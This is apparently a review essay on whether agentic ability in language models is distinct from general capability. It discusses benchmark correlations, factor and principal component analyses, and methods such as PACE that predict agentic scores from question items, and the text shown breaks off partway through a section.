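# Is agentic ability separate from general capability? Evidence from open-weight and proprietary language models

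## What would make agentic ability a separate axis?

Researchers compare language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. For years most benchmarks consisted of questions that a model answers in one go. Many now consist of agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions, sees the results and must reach a goal, such as fixing a bug in a code repository. Agentic ability is whatever makes a model succeed at these tasks. It may be one thing or several, and it may be little more than the general competence that also raises scores on questions. If it is more than that, a buyer or regulator cannot judge how good a model is as an agent from its scores on question benchmarks.

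The issue comes up most sharply when people compare open-weight models with proprietary ones. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek V3.2 or Kimi K2, while a proprietary model, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, is available only through its developer's service. If open-weight models trail proprietary ones by more on agentic tasks than on questions, they may lack something that questions don't measure.

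### One case in two formats

GPQA Diamond, a typical question benchmark, has 198 science questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%, as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains. The standard example of an agentic benchmark is *SWE-bench* (2023), which gives a model a bug report and a complete codebase. The model must produce an edit, and the project's own tests decide whether it works. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that this is harder than writing an isolated piece of code because the relevant context is scattered across many files and the report may not identify the root cause.

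A model cannot do such work alone. It answers one prompt and stops, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), so other software has to run the commands it proposes and feed the results back. This software, called a harness or sometimes a scaffold, gives the model tools, memory and a loop of action and observation.

GPQA and SWE-bench differ in subject as well as format, which complicates any comparison between them. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by presenting the same cases in both formats. One of its examples is a customer whom a company has charged twice.

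| | As a question | As an agentic task |
|---|---|---|
| The model receives | The relevant records and a proposed refund | An instruction to refund the duplicate charge, plus tools for looking up records and issuing refunds |
| The model must | Judge whether the refund is permissible | Find the duplicate, check that it qualifies, look up the amount, issue one correct refund and stop |
| Success means | The right judgment | The right refund, with every required fact established beforehand |

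Three model-harness pairings judged 95% to 99% of 100 matched cases correctly when the cases were posed as questions, but completed only 28% to 52% when they were posed as interactive tasks. Much of that drop comes from having to work out which action to take. When the researchers supplied a candidate action in both formats and added cases where the right answer was to refuse or wait, seven of the eight pairings with enough data scored 5 to 22 points higher on the questions, while the eighth scored 10 points higher on the interactive tasks. Invalidly formatted answers contributed to both the 22-point gap and the eighth pairing's reversed result.

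Unlike the question, the task requires the model to choose actions, including whether to keep looking for evidence. Across ten pairings, in single-action tasks, the model acted before it had the required evidence in between 37% and 67% of the runs in which it acted at all. Once it had the evidence, the action succeeded at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten pairings.

Agentic tasks also require a model to read the results of its actions. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at its second step. The command failed without an error message, and GPT-5 carried on as though it had worked, building a website in the wrong place. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23.

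A run can succeed despite mistakes if the model recovers from them. In 71% of successful runs, the model made at least one error and later corrected it. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs, but the model responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of successes, compared with 37% of failures. Models also need to know when to stop, but only 18% of failed runs ended soon after recovery became impossible.

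Zhao and colleagues traced 57.9% of the decisive errors to misuse of information the model already had or could have checked, and 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill. Careful use of evidence may itself improve as models become more capable in general, so this split does not establish that agentic ability is separate.

Models changing rank between questions and agentic tasks would suggest that agentic ability is a separate axis. A general drop in scores is not enough, because the tasks may simply be harder, and if every model's score fell by a similar amount, a single ranking would still fit both formats. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Long, Bao and Wei (2026) gave ten models medical cases, first with all the facts and then with facts the model had to ask for. Diagnostic success fell by about 20% on average, but unevenly. GPT-5-mini outperformed DeepSeek-v3.2 and GLM-4.6 when it had the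 full record but fell behind both when it had to ask. *MolQuest* (2026) reports a sharper split on chemistry problems, where working step by step with tools raised Qwen3 Max's score by 10.56 points and lowered Kimi K2 Thinking's by 9.25.

Some changes in model rankings come from the harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19% of Zhao and colleagues' tasks in one harness and 40% in another. In Lin and colleagues' tests, GLM-5.2 did worse in its developer's harness than in a generic one, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better in its developer's. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a score as the result of the model and harness together. Anyone who compares models across different harnesses risks mistaking the effect of a harness for a difference in agentic ability.

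### General capability and what is left over

Models that score well on one benchmark mostly score well on others. A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Using the order in which each benchmark ranks models, Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found only positive correlations, but the correlation between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge was just 0.04. Some pairs of tests in its data had as few as five models in common.

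Researchers summarise such patterns with factors. A factor is an unobserved quantity that they infer from the way scores move together. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. General capability, written g, means this common level. If nothing else mattered, every test would obey a one-factor model:

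score = a·g + error

Here a expresses how strongly a given test depends on g, and the error covers luck and the quirks of particular items. A separate agentic ability adds a term:

score = a·g + b·s + error

The term s is whatever helps on agentic tasks beyond general capability (g), and b is how much a test depends on s. For a test that only asks questions, b should be close to zero. Analysts usually define s to be uncorrelated with g, so any part of acting well that rises with general capability already counts under g. The dispute is over the remainder, and someone who denies that s exists can still agree that acting takes skill.

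The residual is a model's score minus a·g, which leaves the part that general capability does not predict. If g predicts 50% on an agentic benchmark and the model scores 60%, the residual is +10 points. The residual includes both b·s and error, which must be separated statistically.

Percentages make that work harder near the ends of the scale. Moving from 50% to 55% eliminates a tenth of failures, while moving from 94% to 99% eliminates five-sixths. Analysts therefore often convert a success rate p to the logarithm of its odds, or logit, ln(p/(1−p)). The first step is 0.20 in logits and the second is 1.84. Without such a conversion, a straight line fitted to scores on a nearly solved test and a hard one leaves residuals that come from the scale alone. But no conversion helps when a test can't distinguish between models. The questions in Lin and colleagues' matched cases were too easy to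 show whether DeepSeek or GLM was more capable. In the same harness, the two models scored 95% and 97% on the questions but 52% and 28% on the tasks.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) warns that g, the dominant factor, can become a stand-in for model size. Kearns also describes what psychologists require before they treat a capability as separate. Mathematics tests, for example, should correlate with one another (convergent validity), and more strongly than they do with tests of history trivia (discriminant validity). Agentic tests have to meet the same standard before agentic ability can count as a separate axis.

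### A high correlation with room to spare

Suppose an agentic test and a general test correlate at 0.9 across many models. The two tests then share 81% of their variance (0.9 squared). The other 19% could reflect a distinct ability, noise, or both.

To separate these, one needs each test's reliability: the share of the variance in its scores that would recur with fresh runs and comparable items. Noise pulls correlations down, and the standard correction divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both are 0.95:

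corrected correlation = 0.9 / √(0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.95

The shared part is now about 90%, which leaves roughly 10% of the agentic test's error-free variance for something else. Because variance depends on the square of the weight, b is still about 0.32, compared with 0.95 for a. Two models with identical general capability, one a standard deviation above average in s and the other a standard deviation below, would differ by 0.64 standard deviations on the agentic test. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is a gap of nine or ten points that would not show up on any general test.

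But the conclusion is fragile. If both reliabilities were 0.90, the corrected correlation would be exactly 1, leaving no residual. Agentic tests can easily be that noisy, because they tend to have few tasks and a model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In Anthropic's example, a model with a 75% chance of success on each attempt succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time. Zhao and colleagues' final set has 89 tasks. With that many, a pass rate of one third has a standard error of about five percentage points if each task is an independent draw, and the pass rates of their 21 pairings of model and harness had a standard deviation of only six points. Comparisons between pairings are less noisy than this suggests, because every pairing was tested on the same tasks, but a study that does not report reliability has not shown that its residual is real.

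The correlation also depends on which models are sampled. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark, which inflates correlations. In the invented example, halving the sample's spread in general capability would lower the corrected correlation from 0.95 to 0.83 without any change in the models or in b. So a correlation of 0.95 over five years of releases is compatible with large differences among the models someone might choose between today.

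### Three senses of "separate"

Like other works, *APTBench* (2025), a benchmark for models early in training, claims that general benchmarks capture multi-step decision-making poorly. This can mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

In the statistical sense, agentic ability is separate if a reliable residual remains in agentic scores after general capability is removed. *AGC-Bench* (2026) ran a similar test on creativity. It found that one factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in 83 models' creativity scores across six domains, and for 76.8% after removing a measure of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. This is the right kind of test, but a single measure of reasoning captures general capability imperfectly, and whatever it misses can look like a separate factor. The statistical claim fails if the residual shrinks towards zero with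 more tasks and repeat runs, with a better measure of general capability, or when all the models run in the same harness.

In the **predictive sense**, agentic ability is a separate axis only if the residual on some agentic tasks predicts results on others. A model that beats expectations at fixing code should also beat them at booking flights or running a web search. DeepSeek v3.2 offers a faint hint of this. It gained from the agentic format in *MolQuest* and overtook GPT-5-mini when Long and colleagues made the models ask for facts. But one model on two benchmarks is far too little evidence. If residuals on one kind of task don't predict results on other kinds, the predictive claim fails, even if each residual is perfectly reliable. The residuals would then reflect a collection of local skills, such as familiarity with Python repositories or prior exposure to a particular benchmark.

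In the training sense, agentic ability is separate if developers can raise it without raising general capability. To test this, researchers would train a model in a reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated workplace with automatic scoring where the model tries things and has its parameters adjusted towards what scored well. They would test the model on agentic tasks and on questions before and after training, using the same harness each time. The harness must stay the same because extra software can raise scores without any change to the model. Lin and colleagues raised GLM-5.2's overall score from 37.7% to 53.9% this way, with software that gathered and organised evidence. The training claim fails if question scores rise in proportion to agentic ones, or if the agentic gain vanishes on tasks unlike those in the training environment. Long and colleagues observed something like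 the reverse separation, in that larger Qwen2.5 models diagnosed better but were hardly more thorough at collecting the facts.

Agentic ability can be separate in the training sense without being separate in the statistical sense, because correlations across released models partly reflect what developers chose to do. If every company improved agentic skill and general knowledge at the same rate, the residual would be close to zero even if the two were easy to train separately. Conversely, a residual may be stable and predictive among existing models but come from a feature, such as size or the mix of training text, that nobody knows how to adjust without also changing general capability.

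## How well do general benchmark scores predict agentic scores?

Epoch AI's median of 0.73 is a rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models. It comes from 17 benchmarks in four categories: mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Agentic tests have no category of their own, so neither the overall median nor the medians within and across categories show how well scores on question-based tests predict agentic scores.

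The collection includes the time horizon, an agentic measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, a gain of 5 points on the index roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, so the 20-point gap would correspond to four doublings, or tasks sixteen times as long.

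*AgentHop* (2026), an agentic test in which models answer questions by following citations from one scientific paper to another, allows a more direct comparison. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with GPQA Diamond across 15 models, and 0.72 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, across 14. Its correlations with other agentic tests were no higher, at 0.70 with Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 0.67 with Humanity's Last Exam when models could use tools. If agentic ability were a strong separate factor, agentic tests should predict one another better than non-agentic tests predict them. But with 15 models, a correlation of 0.73 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35 to 0.90, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected.

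Correlations are lower for visual tests. The ranking on *AgentVQA* (2026), a benchmark of agentic visual understanding, correlated at 0.67 with MMMU-Pro (questions with images), 0.59 with GPQA Diamond and 0.44 with ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts). The researchers used only 150 GPQA questions and 250 from each of the other two. For a model that answers 85% correctly, 150 questions leave a standard error of about three points, enough to change the order of models with similar scores and lower the correlation. Subject matter may also affect the correlation. AgentVQA's section on spatial planning correlated at 0.895 with the physical track of an interactive spatial benchmark, across 12 models.

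### Why the choice of models changes the answer

Mixing models from different years can hide large disagreements between two tests. In a hypothetical set of twelve models, three from each of four years, every newer model beats every older one on both a question test and an agentic test. Within each year, however, the ranking on the agentic test is the reverse of the ranking on the question test. The rank correlation across all twelve is still 0.89, but someone who chose among the three newest models by their question scores would pick the worst agent of the three.

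METR has also measured time horizons for models released over a long period, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Epoch AI says that such long spans help explain why time horizons correlate highly with other benchmarks.

Models of similar strength have the opposite effect. Suppose that an agentic score is the sum of general capability and an independent part with a standard deviation of 5 points. If general capability has a standard deviation of 15 points across the sample, the correlation between general capability and the agentic score is:

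15 / √(15² + 5²) ≈ 0.95

Among recent leading models, the standard deviation of general capability might be only 3 points:

3 / √(3² + 5²) ≈ 0.51

Statisticians call this range restriction. The independent part is the same size in both samples, but it accounts for a much larger share of the differences between models in the second.

The correlation over many years clearly shows that progress in general capability has come with progress on agentic tasks. The correlation among current models shows whether a buyer can use question scores to pick the better agent. The buyer is choosing within a narrow range, so range restriction doesn't need correcting for that purpose. But because of range restriction, a low correlation among similar models doesn't prove that agentic ability has little to do with general capability.

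Correlations based on few models are unstable. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) collected rank correlations between public and hidden agent tests. One correlation of 0.69 from 20 models has a confidence interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.87, and another of −0.13 from 13 models has an interval of −0.64 to 0.45. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and one agent-safety measure fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with twenty.

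Agentic rankings also contain noise that no question test can predict. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) used a statistical model to generate many rankings consistent with each leaderboard's results, then compared them with the published ranking. The median rank correlation was 0.81 for SWE-bench, 0.79 for GAIA (which tests general assistants on web research and tool use) and 0.44 for AssistantBench. A question test that correlated at only 0.4 with AssistantBench might therefore be predicting its ranking almost as well as the noise allows.

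Finally, predictions get worse when the software around the model varies. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers 260 configurations of single agents and teams of agents on six agentic benchmarks. Average scores rose with a general index of model intelligence in all three model families tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But a formula combining model capability with features of the system and the task explained only 37% of the variation in held-out data, or 41% with a capability measure closer to the tasks. Using a team instead of a single agent changed performance by anywhere from +81% on a financial task to −70% on sequential planning.

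### Similar general scores, different agentic scores

*APTBench* contains striking evidence that general benchmark scores predict agentic scores poorly. It compares twelve recent models' published scores on agentic benchmarks with their scores on question benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics) and EvalPlus (short programs). Most of the correlations between the general and agentic benchmarks were negative. Six models with MMLU scores between 86% and 88% differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Qwen3-235B had the highest MMLU score but did worse on Terminal-Bench than many models with lower MMLU scores. GLM-4.5 scored below 80% on GSM8K, yet it fixed about as many bugs as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which both scored above 92%.

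Range restriction explains part of this. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on MMLU and GSM8K, while their SWE-bench Verified scores ran from around 20% to over 60%. The contrast remains when the scores are converted to logits, where going from 86% to 88% is a step of 0.18 and going from 35% to 65% is a step of 1.24. Because the models were so much closer together on MMLU, it had little chance of predicting other differences between them.

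But range restriction pulls a correlation towards zero, not below it, so the negative values need another explanation. They could be due to chance. If the true correlation is 0.3, about one in five samples of ten models will give a negative correlation. Finding many negative correlations adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all come from the same few models.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the general scores belong to base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, while the agentic scores belong to the finished versions. That training could change the ranking. Base models also sometimes fail a test because they do not answer in the expected form. On APTBench's questions, GLM-4.5's base version scored 0% at writing the next command in a bug-fixing run, while Qwen3-1.7B, which is about 200 times smaller, scored 18%. GLM-4.5's low GSM8K score may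 have a similar cause.

Those questions are about plans, commands and code changes that the researchers took mostly from real agentic work, and models' scores on them correlated strongly with their scores on SWE-bench Verified. This suggests that questions with the right content can predict agentic scores among recent models. However, the strong correlation comes from a smaller set of models, which leaves out four whose base versions are not public. One of the four is Qwen3-235B, which has one of the clearest mismatches between MMLU and agentic scores. The correlation also rose when the researchers removed the tasks with very long inputs.

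Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar case about mathematics in *From Atomic to Agentic*. They tested parts of problem-solving separately. In the planning tasks, a model sees a partial solution and chooses the next step. In the feedback tasks, it finds and repairs mistakes in a solution. In the action tasks, it carries out single operations, such as a calculation or a translation into formal language. The researchers compared these scores with results on two ordinary tests, MATH and the harder AIME 2025 (all figures are percentages).

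| Model | MATH | AIME 2025 | Action | Feedback | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 89.3 | 53.7 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 95.7 | 80.6 | 48.3 | 34.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 64.5 | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.0 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 21.4 | 28.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.6 | 15.9 | 67.4 | 40.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 85.9 | 20.0 | 30.5 | 27.2 | 30.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 82.6 | 10.0 | 53.7 | 46.7 | 33.5 |

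Kuang and colleagues cite GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as models with similar mathematics scores but different agentic scores. However, GPT-5.2 leads on all three agentic measures, which is consistent with it being more capable overall and MATH being too easy to show the difference. Both models score 100% on MATH. The same explanation fits Gemini 3 Pro and GLM-4.7, which tie on AIME.

Llama 4 Maverick has the best planning score in the table despite solving only 16% of the AIME problems. Across the seven models, AIME scores have a rank correlation of 0.65 with action scores, 0.34 with feedback scores and −0.02 with planning scores. A narrow range of AIME scores cannot explain the near-zero correlation for planning, because the scores run from 10% to 99%.

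The scoring might explain some of the mismatch with AIME results. The planning score measures how well a model's next step matches the one in a reference solution, so a model with a different but valid plan loses points. When the same seven models had to plan a whole solution instead, the rank correlation with AIME was 0.29. Some of the other low scores seem to reflect trouble with the required format more than a lack of skill. GLM-4.7 solved nearly all the AIME problems but only 43.5% of the plain calculations, fewer than Llama 4 Scout. Only 4.4% of its formal statements compiled, compared with 99.6% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Trouble with formats would hurt an agent too, but it is a narrower problem than poor planning. None of these tests is a full agentic task, because Kuang and colleagues deliberately tested each ability in isolation, outside a working agent.

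*AgentLens* (2026) offers better evidence of real differences among current models. It scores eleven models on long coding jobs in a development environment and compares their ranking with the one from a benchmark composite by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. MiMo V2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 4.9 and 3.8 places higher on the composite than on the coding jobs. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash ranked 3.4 to 3.9 places lower. The confidence intervals for all five differences exclude zero, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

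For the models that ranked lower on the composite, however, the mismatch came mostly from IFBench, which measures instruction following, and τ²-Bench Telecom, an agentic test that simulates customer service. The Claude models did worse as customer-service agents than as coding agents, so part of the apparent gap between general and agentic ability is a gap between two agentic tests.

### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

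Correlations describe models whose scores are already known. A stricter test is to predict the agentic score of a model that played no part in fitting the formula. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this early on. They proposed that a few underlying capabilities lie behind a model's scores on all benchmarks. Three equations connect these capabilities to what researchers can observe:

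1. A model's score on an ordinary benchmark is a weighted sum of its capabilities, with different weights for each benchmark.
2. Within a family of models, each capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same computing power.
3. On a complex task, the logit of a model's error rate is also a weighted sum of the same capabilities.

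The first equation lets researchers work out a model's capabilities from its benchmark scores alone. This is useful for proprietary models, because their developers often don't disclose how much computation they used for training.

Ruan and colleagues identified the capabilities with principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. Across 77 open base models and eight benchmarks, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first was close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second gave extra weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming.

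The researchers tested agentic ability using finished models, both open-weight and proprietary, and two agentic benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They set aside the top tenth of models on each benchmark, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard. Using the weaker models, they fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts agentic scores from the three components, then extended it to predict the scores of the models they had set aside. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate, even though both scored more than 10 points above any model used to fit the curve.

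This was good evidence that agentic scores had risen along with general capability. But it rests on three predictions, two of them for GPT-4. The sample also ranged from small open models to the best proprietary one, and scores are easier to predict across such a wide range. We can infer little from it about models that developers have since trained heavily for agentic work.

The predictor also included more than general capability. It used all three components, and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, had a large weight on both agentic collections. A model could therefore have a higher agentic score than its general capability implies, and so a positive residual, because it is good at programming. Question benchmarks would still predict that score. So predicting agentic scores from question benchmarks does not show that general capability alone is enough to predict them.

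### The 2025 forecasts for SWE-bench Verified

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a similar approach to predict the scores of future models. They fitted a straight line from release date to a measure of general capability, then an S-shaped curve from that measure to a benchmark score. For the measure, they tried both the first principal component of several benchmarks and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer.

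In tests on past data from 38 models, the typical error in predicting the best models' scores was 8.2 percentage points with the first component and 9.5 with Elo. All six benchmarks consisted of questions or instructions, so the tests did not show that the method worked for agentic tasks. The researchers used Elo for the agentic forecasts because almost all leading models had ratings.

The researchers made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. The lower one assumed a simple harness with a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. The higher one used the best published results, which often came from harnesses built for the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one. The researchers forecast scores of 54% with the simple harness and 87% with the best harness for January 2026. They expected the best systems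 to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

The lower forecast was far too low. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a harness with only two tools, a command line and a file editor. The higher forecast was closer but somewhat too high. Anthropic's best figure for the same model was 82.0%, with several attempts in parallel, and in November it reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. The forecasters had expected an elaborate harness to add 33 points by January 2026, but in Anthropic's results the extra attempts added about five.

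The error could have arisen in either step of the forecast. General capability may have risen faster than the straight line allowed, or models may have become better at fixing bugs than their Elo ratings implied. The error therefore doesn't establish that agentic ability rose faster than general capability in 2025. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they fitted their curves mostly to models from before developers began training models to reason at length before answering. Longer reasoning improves answers to hard questions as well as agentic work, so a forecast that didn't account for it would be too low even if general and agentic ability had risen together.

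### PACE: 100 questions in place of an agentic benchmark

The most thorough test of prediction among recent models comes from Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*. They wanted to know whether a small set of cheap questions could stand in for an expensive agentic benchmark. They tested 14 models, seven proprietary and seven open-weight:

- **Proprietary:** GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.
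- **Open-weight:** DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3 Coder 480B.

These models came out within about a year of one another, so the inflation from comparing distant generations is small. They all ran in the same harness, OpenHands, so differences between harnesses don't affect the comparison. The four agentic benchmarks were GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multimodal (bug reports with images such as screenshots) and SWT-Bench, where a model writes tests that expose a bug.

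The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers score every model on 19 non-agentic benchmarks, which together contain 44,238 items.
2. They set one model aside and use only the other 13 to choose items and fit the formula.
3. They choose 100 items in two ways. Some are the items whose results correlate most strongly, positively or negatively, with the agentic scores of the 13 models. Others must also carry a lot of information about the overall pattern of differences between models.
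4. They fit a regression from the 13 models' results on these items to their agentic scores. To keep the formula from fitting noise, they repeat the fit on many random resamples of the agentic tasks.
5. They predict the score of the model they set aside, then start again with a different one until each of the 14 has had a turn.

Setting a model aside is essential when there are thousands of items and so few models. Even if none of the 44,238 items had anything to do with agentic ability, roughly 45 would correlate beyond ±0.8 with the scores of 13 models by chance. A formula built on those items would fit the 13 models very well but fail on the next one. This happened with Lasso, a standard method that chooses items and fits the formula in one step. Its average rank correlation was 0.99 on the models used to fit it but 0.46 on models set aside. PACE's fell only from 0.91 to 0.81.

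| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 84% |

PACE's average error of 3.8 points is roughly half that of an uninformed guess. The closest thing to such a guess in the results is Lasso with its strongest penalty, which discards nearly all the items and predicts something close to the average score. Its error was 7.49 points, with a rank correlation of zero.

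The SWE-bench Verified results show why error alone can mislead. PACE has its smallest error there but also its weakest correlation. The models' scores were close together, so even a poor method would have a small error. At its best setting, Lasso had an error of 2.82 points but a rank correlation of only 0.15. PACE's error was less than a point lower, although it ordered the models much better.

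Squaring the ordinary correlations suggests that PACE explains 37% of the variation in SWE-bench Verified scores and about 61% to 64% in the other three. The unexplained variation does not necessarily reflect a separate agentic ability. GAIA has only 165 tasks, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* shows that its rankings are noisy, so some of its remaining error is probably due to chance. Noise in the agentic scores also affected the fit, as the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39 without the resampling in step 4.

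PACE's figures may also overstate how well it predicts. Eleven of the 14 models have at least one relative from the same developer among the other 13, so the formula is rarely tested on a model from an unfamiliar developer. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, is predicted with Opus 4.5 still in the data, and Kimi K2.5 with Kimi K2. A harder test would set aside all of a developer's models at once, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* did with nine organisations. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for models with a different design or style of training.

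Even so, PACE predicts well in the kind of narrow sample where *APTBench* found almost no relationship. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study used the questions. *APTBench* used overall scores from benchmarks where most models do about equally well, while PACE keeps only the minority of questions that separate the models. PACE also tests only finished models. Individual questions can evidently contain information about agentic performance that is lost in a benchmark's overall score.

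### What the chosen questions measure

If agentic tasks draw on skills that questions already test, PACE should choose items that resemble the task, and in some cases it does. For GAIA, 37 of the 100 items came from PlanBench, which tests planning, and 26 came from IFEval, which tests following precise instructions. For SWT-Bench, 56 came from PlanBench.

For SWE-benchVerified, however, which contains only text, 29 of the 100 chosen items came from VisualPuzzles and 34 from VisualWebBench, which asks about images of web pages. Just seven tested code generation. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models could already do the coding questions, but differed sharply on the visual ones. The chosen items therefore only have to put the models in a similar order to the task, and need not share a skill with it.

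With only 25 items, PACE had an average error of 4.02 points and a rank correlation of 0.83, about as good as with 100. This also suggests that the items may mostly reflect the models' general ranking. Song and colleagues compared PACE with Lasso and another regression method, but not with a plain average of the 19 benchmarks, so it is unclear how much the choice of items improves predictions beyond those based on general capability alone.

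The visual items may also help predict bug fixing only because they largely separate proprietary from open-weight models. Of the seven open-weight models, only Kimi K2.5 accepts images, so questions about images would separate the proprietary models and Kimi K2.5 from the other six, however well those six handle text. If proprietary models also fix more bugs, the formula would reflect the gap between proprietary and open-weight models without showing that general capability explains it.

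Comparing PACE's errors for open-weight and proprietary models would test this. If open-weight models did worse on agentic tasks than their question scores implied, PACE would tend to overestimate their agentic scores and underestimate those of proprietary models. Song and colleagues report only averages over all 14 models, which could hide such a pattern. With seven models in each group, an average error of 3.8 points is consistent with a systematic difference of up to 7.6 points between the groups.

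## Is there an agentic factor once general capability is removed?

PACE can roughly rank recent models, but its errors on individual benchmarks don't show whether the unexplained parts of different agentic scores are correlated. Several researchers have looked for shared patterns in large tables of scores by model and benchmark.

### Epoch AI's two components

The clearest hint of an agentic factor comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published in 2025. It analyses the scores from 39 benchmarks behind the organisation's combined index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index reproduces most of the individual scores well, so the interest lies in what it misses. The analysis uses principal component analysis and then checks the result against noise:

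1. **Choose the data.** Epoch AI kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Where a model had run a benchmark at several reasoning settings, the highest score counted.
2. **Fill the gaps.** The method needs a complete table, but nobody runs every test on every model. For each missing score, the analysis took the five most similar models that had a score and averaged their results in logits, giving closer models more weight.
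3. **Find the first component.** A component is a weighted sum of the benchmark scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first component has the weights that make this sum vary as much as possible between models.
4. **Find the next components.** Each new component again varies as much as possible, but it must be uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.
5. **Compare with noise.** Even random numbers have a largest component, because some columns line up by luck. Parallel analysis repeats the procedure on random tables of the same shape. A component counts as real only if it is larger than the corresponding component of the random tables.

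Suppose there are only two tests, a question test and an agentic test, each with a variance of 1, and their scores correlate at 0.8. The first component is the sum of the two scores divided by √2, and its variance of 1.8 is 90% of the total. The second component is the agentic score minus the question score, also divided by √2, and it has the remaining variance of 0.2. The first component measures how good a model is overall, and the second measures how much better it is at the agentic test than at the question test.

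In the real data, the first component captured about half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar. The twelve largest made up 80% of the total weight and ranged from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test. Agentic tests were among these twelve, with weights of 0.27 for Balrog (playing games), 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified and 0.22 for GSO-Bench (speeding up software). General capability measured this way therefore already includes a good deal of agentic work.

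The second component was barely larger than chance would produce, and the others looked like noise. The second component's four largest positive weights were all for agentic tests: The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work; OSUniverse (0.37) and OSWorld (0.35), where models operate a desktop computer; and the Factorio Learning Environment (0.33), where they build factories in a video game. These four tests account for 54% of the component's total squared weight. The largest negative weights were for VideoMME (−0.35), which tests understanding of videos; VPCT (−0.28), which tests predictions of where a ball will roll; and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

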